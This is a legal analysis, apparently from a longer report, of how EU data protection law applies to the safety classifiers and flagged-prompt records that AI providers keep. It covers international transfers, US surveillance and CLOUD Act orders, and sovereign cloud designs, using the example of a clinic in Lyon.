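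The High Court's ruling on privacy notices may cause clinics more immediate trouble. The court confirmed that a controller has to name the countries to which it transfers data. Neither OpenAI nor AWS names the countries where its reviewers work, so a clinic that relied on their terms alone could not write an accurate notice for its patients.

### A European subsidiary with a foreign parent

The French firm could instead buy the model from the provider's Irish subsidiary and have it run only in the EU. The EDPB discusses a similar arrangement, in which a Danish company uses a European processor whose parent is outside the EU. It finds no transfer as long as all the processing takes place in the EU and nobody outside the EU, including the parent, can see the data. If the subsidiary obeyed a foreign government's demand for the data, the disclosure would be a transfer. The Danish company has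 to consider that possibility before it signs, because the GDPR allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

A safety check can easily violate the condition about access. Many providers want one team to look for patterns across all their customers, and if the team is in San Francisco and can open the Irish subsidiary's records, the subsidiary is sharing them with its parent. Sending inference to Virginia at busy hours also violates the condition. So a European contract keeps the check outside Chapter V only if the provider also keeps the classifier, the record and the reviewers in Europe.

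### Whose purpose the check serves

While the American company is answering the question, the roles are fairly clear. The clinic decided to use the assistant on its patients' details, so it is the controller. The French firm is its processor, and the American company is a sub-processor. The American company's role in the safety check is less clear, because it is also checking whether somebody has broken its own rules.

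The provider's documentation supports the view that it is a controller for this part. OpenAI describes its abuse logs as necessary to enforce its usage policies and agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, and says it does so to enforce its usage policy. The clinic did not choose what the classifier looks for, and cannot adjust the threshold for a flag or read the results. In separate guidance on controllers and processors, the EDPB reserves certain decisions for the controller, including which data to process, for how long, and who may see them. For abuse logs, the provider makes nearly all of those decisions.

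The provider can reply that the customer bought a service with the check built in and, by signing the contract, instructed the provider to run it. Email companies filter spam on the same basis. The GDPR also requires processors themselves to keep processing secure, and the customer benefits if criminals cannot use the service. This argument is good for a filter that blocks harmful answers inside the clinic's own assistant, especially if the French firm can adjust it, and for detecting attacks on the provider's computers. It is much weaker for a record that the provider uses to decide which customers to drop, or for comparisons across many customers who did not ask to be compared.

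Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing, whatever the contract calls it. The EDPB applies the article to the subsidiary in the Danish example if it hands over data against its customer's instructions. The article could also apply to a provider whose contract limits it to following instructions, if it uses flagged prompts for something the contract does not cover. A provider that wants to be a controller cannot rely on Article 28(10), because it takes effect only after a breach. It has to say openly in its terms that it is a controller and find its own legal ground for the processing.

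The most defensible view is that the American company is a processor when it filters the answer and a controller when it keeps and compares records to enforce its own policy. The GDPR supports dividing the roles this way, because the EDPB assigns them according to what each party does in each case. A court might also find that the provider and its customer are joint controllers of part of the check, if both had a say in why and how that part is done.

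The provider's role does not affect whether there is a transfer, since an importer can be either a controller or a processor, but it makes a large difference to the clinic. If the provider is only a processor, the clinic is responsible for the check. The clinic must have a contract that covers the check, know how long the scores are kept, and be able to have them deleted, although it probably cannot inspect any of this. If the provider is a controller, the clinic is giving patients' data to another company for that company's own purposes, so it needs a legal ground and must tell patients. In France, it must also consider medical secrecy. The provider must give patients an explanation and answer their requests, though it has no relationship with them and may not know who they are. The standard contract terms for the transfer also differ between the two cases.

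### Whether a score is personal data

Everything so far assumes that the data crossing the border is personal. The prompt from Lyon clearly is, if it includes the patient's name. If the provider deletes the text and keeps only the line "self-harm, 0.93" with a time and an account number, that record can still be personal data under the GDPR, even though OpenAI's promises about data location don't seem to cover it.

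Personal data are any information that relates to an identifiable person. The closest precedent on whether a score "relates to" someone is probably a 2017 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. A classifier's score is also a judgment of what somebody wrote. Whether anyone can identify that person is a harder question, and the Court gave its main ruling on it in September 2025.

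That case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It then replaced names with codes and passed the comments to its contractor, Deloitte, which it had not listed as a recipient, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* recounts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found a breach. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set the annulment aside.

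Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. The Court also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that this depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The Court decided the case under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which has the same definitions as the GDPR, so Baker Botts expects in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the ruling will be directly relevant to companies.

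Applied to safety records, the test gives different answers for the same kind of score:

| What the provider holds | Can it reasonably identify a person? | Personal data for the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the patient's name | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt with a code in place of the name | Sometimes, from a rare illness or by asking the firm for the key | Depends on the text and the contract |
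| Score on a clinic worker's own account | Yes, from the account details | Yes |
| Score on one account that hundreds of clinics share | Hard without the French firm's logs | Often not |
| Monthly number of flags for all of France | No | No |

The fourth row is less favorable to providers than it looks. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a visitor's internet address can be personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means of getting the visitor's name from their internet company. A provider that can require the French firm to investigate a flagged request may have similar means. Enforcement often depends on finding the person responsible, so a provider that says its scores help with enforcement cannot easily argue that they identify nobody. The score is personal data for the French firm in any case, because the firm can match the request to its own logs.

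The ruling also qualifies the usual statement that pseudonymised data remain personal data. They do for a company that holds the key or can reasonably get it. Whether a recipient outside Europe could get the key from a European colleague would therefore matter a great deal for the coded data that Microsoft may keep there.

The clinic should name the AI provider in its privacy notice even if it sends only coded text and the provider cannot identify anyone. The Court assessed the duty to tell people who will receive their data from the position of the controller, which knows who those people are when it collects the data. The Court did not decide whether the controller's position also determines what counts as a transfer. If it does, a coded prompt sent to Virginia is a transfer even if the American company could never trace the patient. If the recipient's position counts instead, good coding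 could take many prompts outside Chapter V. Until a court decides, a cautious clinic would assume that the transfer rules apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data so that whether data counts as personal depends on whether the recipient can identify the person. That would strengthen the providers' argument about coded records, but it would not help them with prompts that name people or scores attached to a worker's account.

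### Health data and suspected offences

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless a listed exception applies. The prompt about the tablets is clearly health data, and the score may be as well. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the details people enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription, because they allow conclusions about the customer's health. A high self-harm score linked to a patient seems to allow a more serious conclusion. The score might be wrong, since the clinic was asking about an overdose that had already happened, but an inaccurate record can still be personal data.

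The clinic can rely on the exception for medical care, which requires that somebody bound by professional secrecy does the processing or is responsible for it. The American company can rely on it too, as long as it is the clinic's processor. If it were a controller enforcing its own policy, it would need a different exception. It could hardly get explicit consent from a patient it has never met. The exception for protecting a person's life applies only if the person cannot consent, and the one for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. So the stronger the argument that the provider is a controller, the harder it is to see how it can lawfully retain a clinic's flagged prompt. This gives providers a strong reason to call themselves processors and clinics a strong reason to ask for zero data retention.

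Under Article 10, a company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law allows it. French law lists who may do so, including companies preparing a court case as victims. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Article 10 covers information about criminal proceedings even if the person was later acquitted.

It is less clear that Article 10 covers a classifier's flag, because the flag comes before any proceedings. A flag for a possible breach of the provider's self-harm rule is not an allegation of a crime. A flag for fraud or for sexual images of children is much closer to one, particularly if a reviewer has confirmed it and the provider has linked it to a named clinic worker. Providers could reduce the risk by recording which of their own rules a prompt seems to break instead of naming a crime, though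 a regulator would probably consider how the company uses the record as well as how it is labelled.

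## What makes such a transfer lawful, and how secure is that footing?

The French firm needs one legal ground for checking the Lyon prompt and another for sending it abroad. Chapter V of the GDPR offers three kinds of ground for the transfer, in a fixed order. The first is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the exporter can use contractual or similar safeguards. If those are unavailable too, it can turn to a short list of exceptions, which suit a single emergency much better than a provider's daily shortage of chips.

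The choice of ground also determines who studies the foreign law. Under an adequacy decision, the Commission has already done so, and the firm can send data to New Zealand almost as freely as to Belgium. Under safeguards, the firm and its provider have to study the law themselves and write down what they find. If a regulator finds a gap in that study, it can fine the firm heavily, as happened to TikTok.

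### Contracts and exceptions

The usual safeguard is standard contractual clauses written by the Commission. The parties may not weaken them, and people such as the patient can enforce some of them against the foreign company. The clauses come in four versions, depending on whether each party is a controller or a processor. The version for one processor hiring another fits as long as the American company is only answering the clinic's question.

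None of the four versions of the EU's standard contractual clauses fits well once the American company keeps a flagged prompt to enforce its own rules. No version lets a European processor pass its customer's data to a company that will use the data for its own purposes. The clinic could sign the controller-to-controller version directly with the American company, but the two normally have no contract with each other.

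Corporate groups can instead ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules. These might cover a flagged prompt that a provider's Irish subsidiary shares with reviewers at its Australian one. The GDPR also allows transfers under approved codes of conduct and certification.

Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, writes in *Derogations for specific situations* that a company relying on an Article 49 exception should be able to show why it could not use a safeguard. Thomas Helbing, a data protection lawyer, writes that in case of doubt no exception applies, and that most exceptions justify only occasional transfers.

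An exporter may send data abroad to protect somebody's life if that person cannot consent. The Lyon prompt might just qualify if the patient were unconscious and no European computer could answer in time. The next prompt, which asks for help with a referral letter, does not qualify, but the routing software treats both prompts alike.

A provider would have a weak argument for calling peak-time transfers occasional. Microsoft describes its peak periods as typically limited in duration, but a company that builds a switch for busy hours expects them to recur. The exception of last resort, for an exporter's "compelling legitimate interests", is no better. It covers only a limited number of people, and the exporter has to inform both the regulator and the person concerned, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Article 49 derogations summary table with examples*.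 Notifying the French regulator of transfers that recur every day would be impractical.

### One capacity rule, three legal positions

| Destination | Adequacy decision | What would make the Lyon transfer lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Only for companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework | The recipient's certification, or clauses if it has none |
| Toronto | Only for recipients subject to Canada's commercial privacy law | The recipient's status under that law, or clauses if it falls outside |
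| Sydney | None | Clauses, with a written assessment of Australian law |

The Data Privacy Framework is a list that American companies join by publicly promising to follow a set of privacy principles. More than 3,700 organisations were on it in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The French firm has to check whether the particular company that receives the prompt is on the list. If the model provider is on the list but rents chips in Virginia from a company that is not, the provider's certification does not cover that company, and the provider has to bind it by contract.

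Canada's adequacy decision dates from the beginning of the century. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decisions* (January 2024) covers it along with ten other older decisions and describes it as applying to commercial operators. A cloud company's Canadian subsidiary should qualify because it sells computing, but a Canadian public body that lent spare computers probably would not.

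*Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*, published by Slovakia's data protection office, lists the countries that the European Commission has approved. New Zealand is on the list, but Australia is not. A prompt sent to Sydney therefore needs contractual clauses, and somebody has to assess Australian law, including a 2018 act that lets agencies order technology companies to help them gain access to communications.

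A load balancer, the software that spreads requests across data centres, picks a destination when each request arrives, without any information about adequacy. If the worker in Lyon asks about the tablets and then rewords the question, the first version could go to Toronto under an adequacy decision and the second, a few seconds later, to Sydney under a contract.

The firm has to prepare for every country its requests might reach, so its paperwork must cover the destination with the weakest legal footing. It needs the Australian assessment even if only one request a month goes there. Microsoft tells customers which three countries are involved, but its flex routing page doesn't give the legal ground for transfers to each. The setting is also all or nothing, so an administrator who is comfortable with Canada but uneasy about Australia has to accept both or refuse both.

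Storing the safety record can add another transfer. If the check runs in Toronto but the provider stores flagged text in the United States, as Anthropic does for its direct customers, the adequacy decision for Canada covers only the transfer to Toronto.

### What the Court of Justice objected to

Providers use the legal ground for transfers to the United States more than any other, and it has also failed most often. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier frameworks, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Lawyers call the judgments Schrems I and Schrems II after Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaints about Facebook led to both.

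The Schrems II ruling (case C-311/18) depended largely on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under that section, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent a special court their procedures for choosing targets and handling the information collected. If the court approved, the government could order communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad for up to a year. The court didn't approve individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). American intelligence officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Companies that store or process other people's data have to help, which very probably includes large AI providers.

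In 2020 the Court found that American law did not adequately limit surveillance of foreigners, so the interference with their rights went further than was strictly necessary. It also found that Europeans had no effective way to challenge the surveillance, because the ombudsperson the United States had offered them was part of the State Department and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

Standard contractual clauses survived, but because a contract between two companies does not bind a government, the exporter has to check whether the destination country's law lets the importer keep its promises. If it doesn't, the exporter has to add protection or stop sending data. This condition causes most of the present difficulty.

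### A repealed law that still operates

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection continues. Under the transition rules, existing orders stay in force until they run out, and lawmakers and congressional aides say the surveillance court approved the latest one-year authorisation in March. The agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. A company that refused an order because the law has expired would risk contempt of court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court upheld its power over such orders in 2008, after a predecessor law had lapsed.

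Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to revive the section before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill, but in mid-November Congress had not settled whether the bill would include it. Opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want a warrant requirement first. That requirement would not help a patient in Lyon, because it would cover only searches for Americans' communications.

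If Congress does nothing, Europeans gain more, because after March the government would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That is much closer to what the Court of Justice wanted in 2020. But this outcome is far from certain. Two Republican committee chairs have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An exporter that writes an assessment in December 2026 should treat section 702 as still in force.

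### The third framework

The Data Privacy Framework, in force since July 2023, relies on President Biden's Executive Order 14086. The order limits American signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. It also provides for a Data Protection Review Court, where Europeans can have complaints about surveillance reviewed.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision (case T-553/23). He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed every claim on 3 September 2025. BCLP's *The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* notes that the Commission can keep reviewing the framework as American law changes. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025,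 according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

In an annulment case, EU judges assess the contested decision on the facts and law at the date it was adopted, here July 2023. Much has changed in the US government since then, but those changes fall outside the court's review.

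The first change came in January 2025, when President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog whose tasks include reviewing how the agencies apply Biden's order. This left the board without the three members it needs for a quorum. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, told Just Security that the framework had relied substantially on the board's independent reporting. A judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals of LeBlanc and Edward Felten were unlawful, but an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended the ruling. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court rules on a similar question, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025).

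In that judgment, *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces most certified companies' promises, so it would act if a provider mishandled flagged prompts received under the framework. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the chair of the European Data Protection Board (Talus, 2026) reminded the Commission that its own decision cites the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked it to assess the consequences. The Commission's decision names the FTC more than 250 times, according to a letter from Schrems's organisation, noyb (2026), which argues that no other American body could replace it.

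US and EU officials are less worried about the ruling. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework for the US government, told a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce everything it could before, and that complaints reach it only after the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration have failed to resolve them. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access. On government access, Propp and Swire argue in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* that the review court survives.

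They are probably right about the review court. It rests on an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, whereas the Supreme Court was ruling on limits that Congress had placed on the president. But a president can withdraw an executive order. Greenstein's argument is less convincing. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an effective and independent regulator, and it is hard to call a commissioner independent if the president can dismiss them over a decision, however few complaints arrive.

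Schrems was preparing a new challenge in August but had not filed it by 19 November. His route could be more dangerous than Latombe's. In the first Schrems case, which reached Luxembourg through an Irish court, the Court of Justice said it had to take account of events after the Commission's decision. In a new case by that route, it would have to consider the dismissals and the Slaughter ruling, which may fall outside Latombe's appeal.

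The framework is valid law for now, and a French firm may rely on it for transfers to Virginia, but it would be unwise for the contract to rely on it alone.

### If the framework fell

The consequences depend on why the Court struck it down. If the reason was the FTC's loss of independence, standard contractual clauses would be unaffected, since European regulators and courts enforce them. Providers commonly include these clauses in their contracts as a fallback, so prompts could keep going to Virginia while lawyers wrote the assessments.

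If the Court instead found, as it did in 2020, that American agencies had too much access to the data, the clauses would work only with extra protection, because an importer that signs them is subject to the same surveillance law. Encrypting the text and keeping the key in Europe would not be enough, because the text has to be decrypted for the model to process it. In recommendations from 2021, the EDPB wrote that it could not think of an effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. On that reading, the Lyon prompt could not lawfully be sent to Virginia, and probably neither could any prompt with a name in it. The Court allowed no grace period when it ruled in 2020.

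A provider could stop new prompts from crossing the Atlantic fairly quickly by changing a routing setting, but records already stored in the US would be harder to deal with. Anthropic keeps flagged chats long enough that a 2027 ruling against such transfers could leave it with European text from as far back as 2025 stored there. OpenAI would have to find another place for the copies it makes of ChatGPT Business conversations for safety monitoring.

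The one precedent for stored data dates from May 2023, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion over its transfers of Facebook data and gave it six months to stop unlawfully storing European users' data in the United States. The new framework took effect before the deadline, so it never became clear how Meta would have separated those data from the rest. Flagged prompts should be easier to separate if the provider has recorded which customer each came from. Some providers would presumably resist deleting them, because they would lose the evidence on which they had banned accounts.

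### Assessing a store of flagged prompts

The clauses require a written study, which lawyers call a transfer impact assessment. The Lyon firm's assessment should cover inference and the safety record separately, because the record is exposed for much longer.

The store of flagged prompts is also much smaller than the full traffic and much more sensitive. A classifier has picked out the conversations that look like self-harm, fraud or violence, and has dropped most of the requests for help with letters. Some of what remains will be mistakes, such as a clinic's question about an overdose, and a foreign official who reads the file may not realise that. For each such store, the firm would need answers to questions like these:

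- What does the store hold, and does it name people, such as patients, who never used the service?
- Which companies can open it, from which countries, and to whom may they pass it on?
- How long do the text and the score last?
- Which authorities could demand the records, and has the provider received such demands before?
- May the provider tell its customer about a demand, or can the foreign law forbid that?
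- Could the provider remove names before storing the text, or keep the store in Europe?

Most customers could not complete that list from the published terms, because several providers do not say where their reviewers work. Customers would also have difficulty listing past government demands for data, because American secrecy rules limit what a company may disclose about orders under section 702.

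The risk to the Lyon patient is arguably small, because the agencies choose targets by identifiers such as email addresses and the patient has no account with the provider. The risk is greater for a person who uses a chatbot under their own email address, and greater still for a journalist or an exiled politician. An assessment for a medical assistant might therefore conclude that a demand is unlikely but would have serious effects, and somebody would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

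The last question on the list is the one the firm can do something about. Storage and human review don't need scarce chips, so keeping the flagged text in Europe costs a provider much less than keeping all inference there. Microsoft already does this for the models it hosts on Azure. Removing names would also help more if the EU adopted the Commission's proposed definition of personal data, since some coded records might then need no legal ground for transfer.

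### What a regulator accepted

The best worked example of such an assessment concerns the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, which the European Data Protection Supervisor began investigating in May 2021, after Schrems II. According to the Supervisor's March 2024 announcement of its findings, *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*, the Commission had not worked out which personal data would go to which recipients in which countries, or why. It had signed standard contractual clauses with Microsoft in the United States without mapping the transfers or assessing their impact. It also had not examined the laws of all the countries to which the contract allowed data to go.

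The Supervisor ordered the Commission to suspend, from 9 December 2024, all data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision. If the Commission had been using the Lyon assistant, the order would have stopped prompts from going to Sydney but not to a certified recipient in Virginia.

The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025. In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, Wiewiórowski (2025), who heads the office, accepted binding instructions to Microsoft and its subcontractors and a contract that names the permitted countries, recipients and purposes. He also took account of the EU Data Boundary and of Microsoft's efforts to move more of its staff and data centres into the EU. The remaining transfers to countries without an adequacy decision could rely on the exception for important reasons of public interest. The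 Commission had shown that these transfers were small-scale and "exceptional and occasional".

The European Commission was able to rely on a last-resort exception, but a private clinic should not expect the same. The Commission's case fell under the separate regulation for EU institutions, it could cite its public tasks, and it could negotiate contract terms that a small software firm in Lyon could never obtain. The European Data Protection Supervisor also cautions in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) that closing the case did not confirm the Commission's compliance with the rest of the regulation.

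The settlement also predates flex routing. Wiewiórowski relied on a boundary that Microsoft had just finished and on evidence that data rarely left it. A customer with flex routing on lets prompts leave whenever demand peaks, possibly for a country without an adequacy decision, and would struggle to describe those transfers as exceptional. Turning it off would bring the customer closer to the arrangement that Wiewiórowski approved.

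## Can a foreign government obtain safety records kept in Europe?

Storing flagged prompts in Europe solves much of the transfer problem. But if an American company runs the storage, an American judge can order it to hand the prompts over, and the GDPR may forbid it to obey. Several cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services meant to prevent this conflict. These can protect ordinary stored files fairly well, but safety records are harder to protect because somebody at the provider usually has to be able to read them.

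### What an American order reaches

In a narcotics investigation, an American judge issued a warrant for data that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to produce it, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law on stored communications did not reach data abroad. The dispute was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Court declared the case moot the next month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

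The central rule, now in the U.S. Code as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires companies that offer communication or remote computing services to disclose communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether stored inside or outside the United States. Remote computing means selling storage or processing to the public over a network, which seems to describe what AI providers do.

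The American government defends the rule as ordinary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists 16 countries, including France and Ireland, that claim a similar power over data stored abroad. The EU has since adopted its own version, under which, since August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one member state can order a provider in another to produce electronic evidence, wherever the provider stores it. Europeans therefore have little ground to object that American orders ignore where data is stored. Their stronger objection is that an American order can override European limits on disclosure without involving a European judge.

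Orders under FISA section 702 are a separate matter.

### One warrant for prompts in Frankfurt

Suppose American investigators looking into forged opioid prescriptions sold in Ohio learn that somebody wrote them with the Lyon assistant, using one clinic's account. A classifier had flagged several of the prompts for fraud. The model provider, an American company whose Irish subsidiary contracts with European customers, keeps the flagged prompts in Frankfurt.

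The investigators need a warrant to get the text. They must convince a judge, with sworn facts, that there is probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the account holds evidence of a specific crime. The warrant must describe the material it covers, so they could not use it to get every prompt flagged for fraud in France.

American investigators may be able to get a classifier's score more easily than the message it scored. The law lets them obtain records about a customer with a court order that requires a weaker showing than they need for the contents of messages. A score could count as such a record or as a description of what the message contained, and the 1986 statute does not settle which.

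Next, the court needs jurisdiction over the company, which is simple if investigators serve the warrant on the American parent. They must also show that the parent controls the Frankfurt records. The CLOUD Act does not define control, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. In other kinds of case, American courts often ask whether a company has the legal right or the practical ability to get the documents. If safety staff in San Francisco can open the Frankfurt store, the parent can hardly deny control. If only the subsidiary's employees can open it, the parent has a stronger argument, but prosecutors would reply that a parent can usually tell its subsidiary what to do.

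The provider then has 14 days to challenge the order under the Act's own provision, which applies only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies by signing an agreement with the United States under which each side lifts its legal barriers to the other's orders. The United Kingdom and Australia have done so. Talks with the EU began in 2019 but had produced no agreement by mid-2025. Without one, a provider cannot use this provision to object that disclosure would break French or Irish law.

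The provider can still ask the judge to weigh the conflict with foreign law under the older doctrine of comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. The judge has much more discretion under that doctrine. The provider can also ask prosecutors to narrow the request or to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which European authorities collect the evidence and pass it on. The Department of Justice acknowledges that the treaty process can take many months.

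### The same warrant under European law

Article 48 of the GDPR appears to counter the CLOUD Act directly. It makes foreign court orders to hand over personal data enforceable in the EU only if they rest on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. If US investigators sent a warrant straight to a company's Irish subsidiary, the article would apply, and the subsidiary should normally refer them to the Irish authorities.

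The US government can avoid Article 48 of the GDPR by sending its order to a provider's American parent company. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) state that the article does not cover an order that a government sends to a parent company in its own country, even if the parent then asks its European subsidiary for the data. This is the easiest way to serve an order on an American provider, so the article gives less protection than its wording suggests.

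Passing the prompts to the parent is still a transfer, though the parent's certification under the Data Privacy Framework might make that part lawful. The subsidiary also needs a legal basis for the disclosure itself, under Article 6, and this is harder to find:

- A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or national law, for instance through a treaty. An American warrant alone does not create one.
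- Performance of a contract is out, in the EDPB's view, and consent will usually be inappropriate. A forger would hardly give it anyway.
- Protecting somebody's vital interests can work in cases such as a child's abduction, but forged prescriptions would rarely qualify.
- The company's legitimate interests might suffice in exceptional circumstances. However, when the EDPB considered the CLOUD Act in 2019, it thought that the rights of the person concerned would override a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties.

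The EDPB wrote this analysis for orders sent directly to European companies, but Article 6 applies to the subsidiary too. The subsidiary is therefore probably not allowed to hand over the prompts, and the parent may be in contempt of court if it does not get them.

Under the guidelines, a company may not rely on its legitimate interests to collect and store data just in case the police ask for it, if the storage is unrelated to its own business. A provider that keeps flagged prompts to enforce its usage policy can argue that the storage serves its business, but this would be harder to defend if it kept them much longer than enforcement required.

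Who gets to refuse a foreign demand also depends on whether the provider is a processor or a controller. A processor has to tell the controller about the demand without undue delay and should follow the controller's instructions. Only EU or national law can excuse it from telling the controller, so an American gag order would not. If the provider is a processor for the flagged prompts, the clinic should hear about the warrant and can object. If the provider is a controller for them, as it probably is when it enforces its own policy, it decides alone, and the clinic may never find out.

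These protections apply only to records kept in Europe. Investigators who want OpenAI's safety copies of ChatGPT Business conversations, or the data of Anthropic's direct customers, can serve legal demands on those companies in the United States without going through a European subsidiary.

### How often it happens

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. According to heise's *Not sovereign* (2025), he also said that Microsoft has to comply with valid orders and that such a disclosure had never happened.

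Microsoft gave figures eleven months later, when its French president, Corine de Bilbao, testified before a National Assembly inquiry alongside Amazon and Google (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said under oath that Microsoft had never handed over data from a European public administration, and that there had been one case involving private companies in the past three years. She added that Microsoft contests every request in court. Arnaud David of AWS said that no request had led AWS to give the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

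The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the companies would have to hand over the data once they had lost every appeal. De Bilbao said she was not a specialist and offered a written reply. David said the question had never arisen for AWS. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said the company complies with judges' orders, whether the judge is German, Chilean, American or French. Chatelain took the other two answers as a yes.

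Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry and is also challenging the Data Privacy Framework in court, doubted the figures because some American requests are secret. David had said that AWS's count covered every kind of request. That is hard to reconcile with Geraud de Lescazes's statement that American rules allow Google to publish only a broad range, from 0 to 500, for surveillance requests.

The companies' figures are probably a fair guide to ordinary criminal warrants, and they suggest that a French clinic runs a small risk. They are a poorer guide to safety records because they cover all stored customer data, mostly emails and files, and do not count flagged prompts separately. Prompts that a classifier has already sorted by suspected offence would be more useful to an investigator than a random mailbox.

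David also argued that the law requires a company to hand over only what it can technically reach, and that AWS's Nitro hardware prevents its staff from reaching customers' data. This is a good argument for files on a customer's own server, but it fails for the prompts that AWS keeps for human review of Claude Fable, because AWS staff must be able to read them. De Bilbao's similar point, that Microsoft cannot produce data if the customer holds the encryption keys, fails for the same reason, since a Microsoft reviewer cannot judge a flagged prompt that only the customer can decrypt.

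### Three sovereign designs

A European company may own a sovereign cloud, or a European subsidiary of an American company may run it. European staff operate it on a network separate from the supplier's other data centres, and customers can often keep their encryption keys with another firm.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in Germany. Amazon still owns it, but only European staff handle access to the data centres, technical support and customer service. AWS keeps a copy of the source code in Europe so that the service could continue if the connection to the rest of the world failed.

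S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology. The French state is Thales's largest shareholder, and Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. In December 2025 the S3NS service obtained SecNumCloud, the French security agency's qualification for sensitive data. SecNumCloud requires protection from non-European law and limits foreign shareholdings, so Google could not get it for a service of its own.

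Bleu, a joint company of Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's technology. Microsoft has no stake in it, and Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. In May 2026 Bleu did not yet have the SecNumCloud qualification.

| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon | Thales | Orange and Capgemini |
| Who runs the classifier | AWS's European staff, presumably | S3NS, presumably | Bleu, presumably |
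| Who updates it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who reads flagged text | AWS staff, for models that require review; no country named | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who holds the keys | AWS, or a firm such as Thales or Devoteam | Not stated | Not stated |
| What returns to the model's maker | No text; nothing stated about scores | Not stated | Nothing automatic, if the disconnection is complete |

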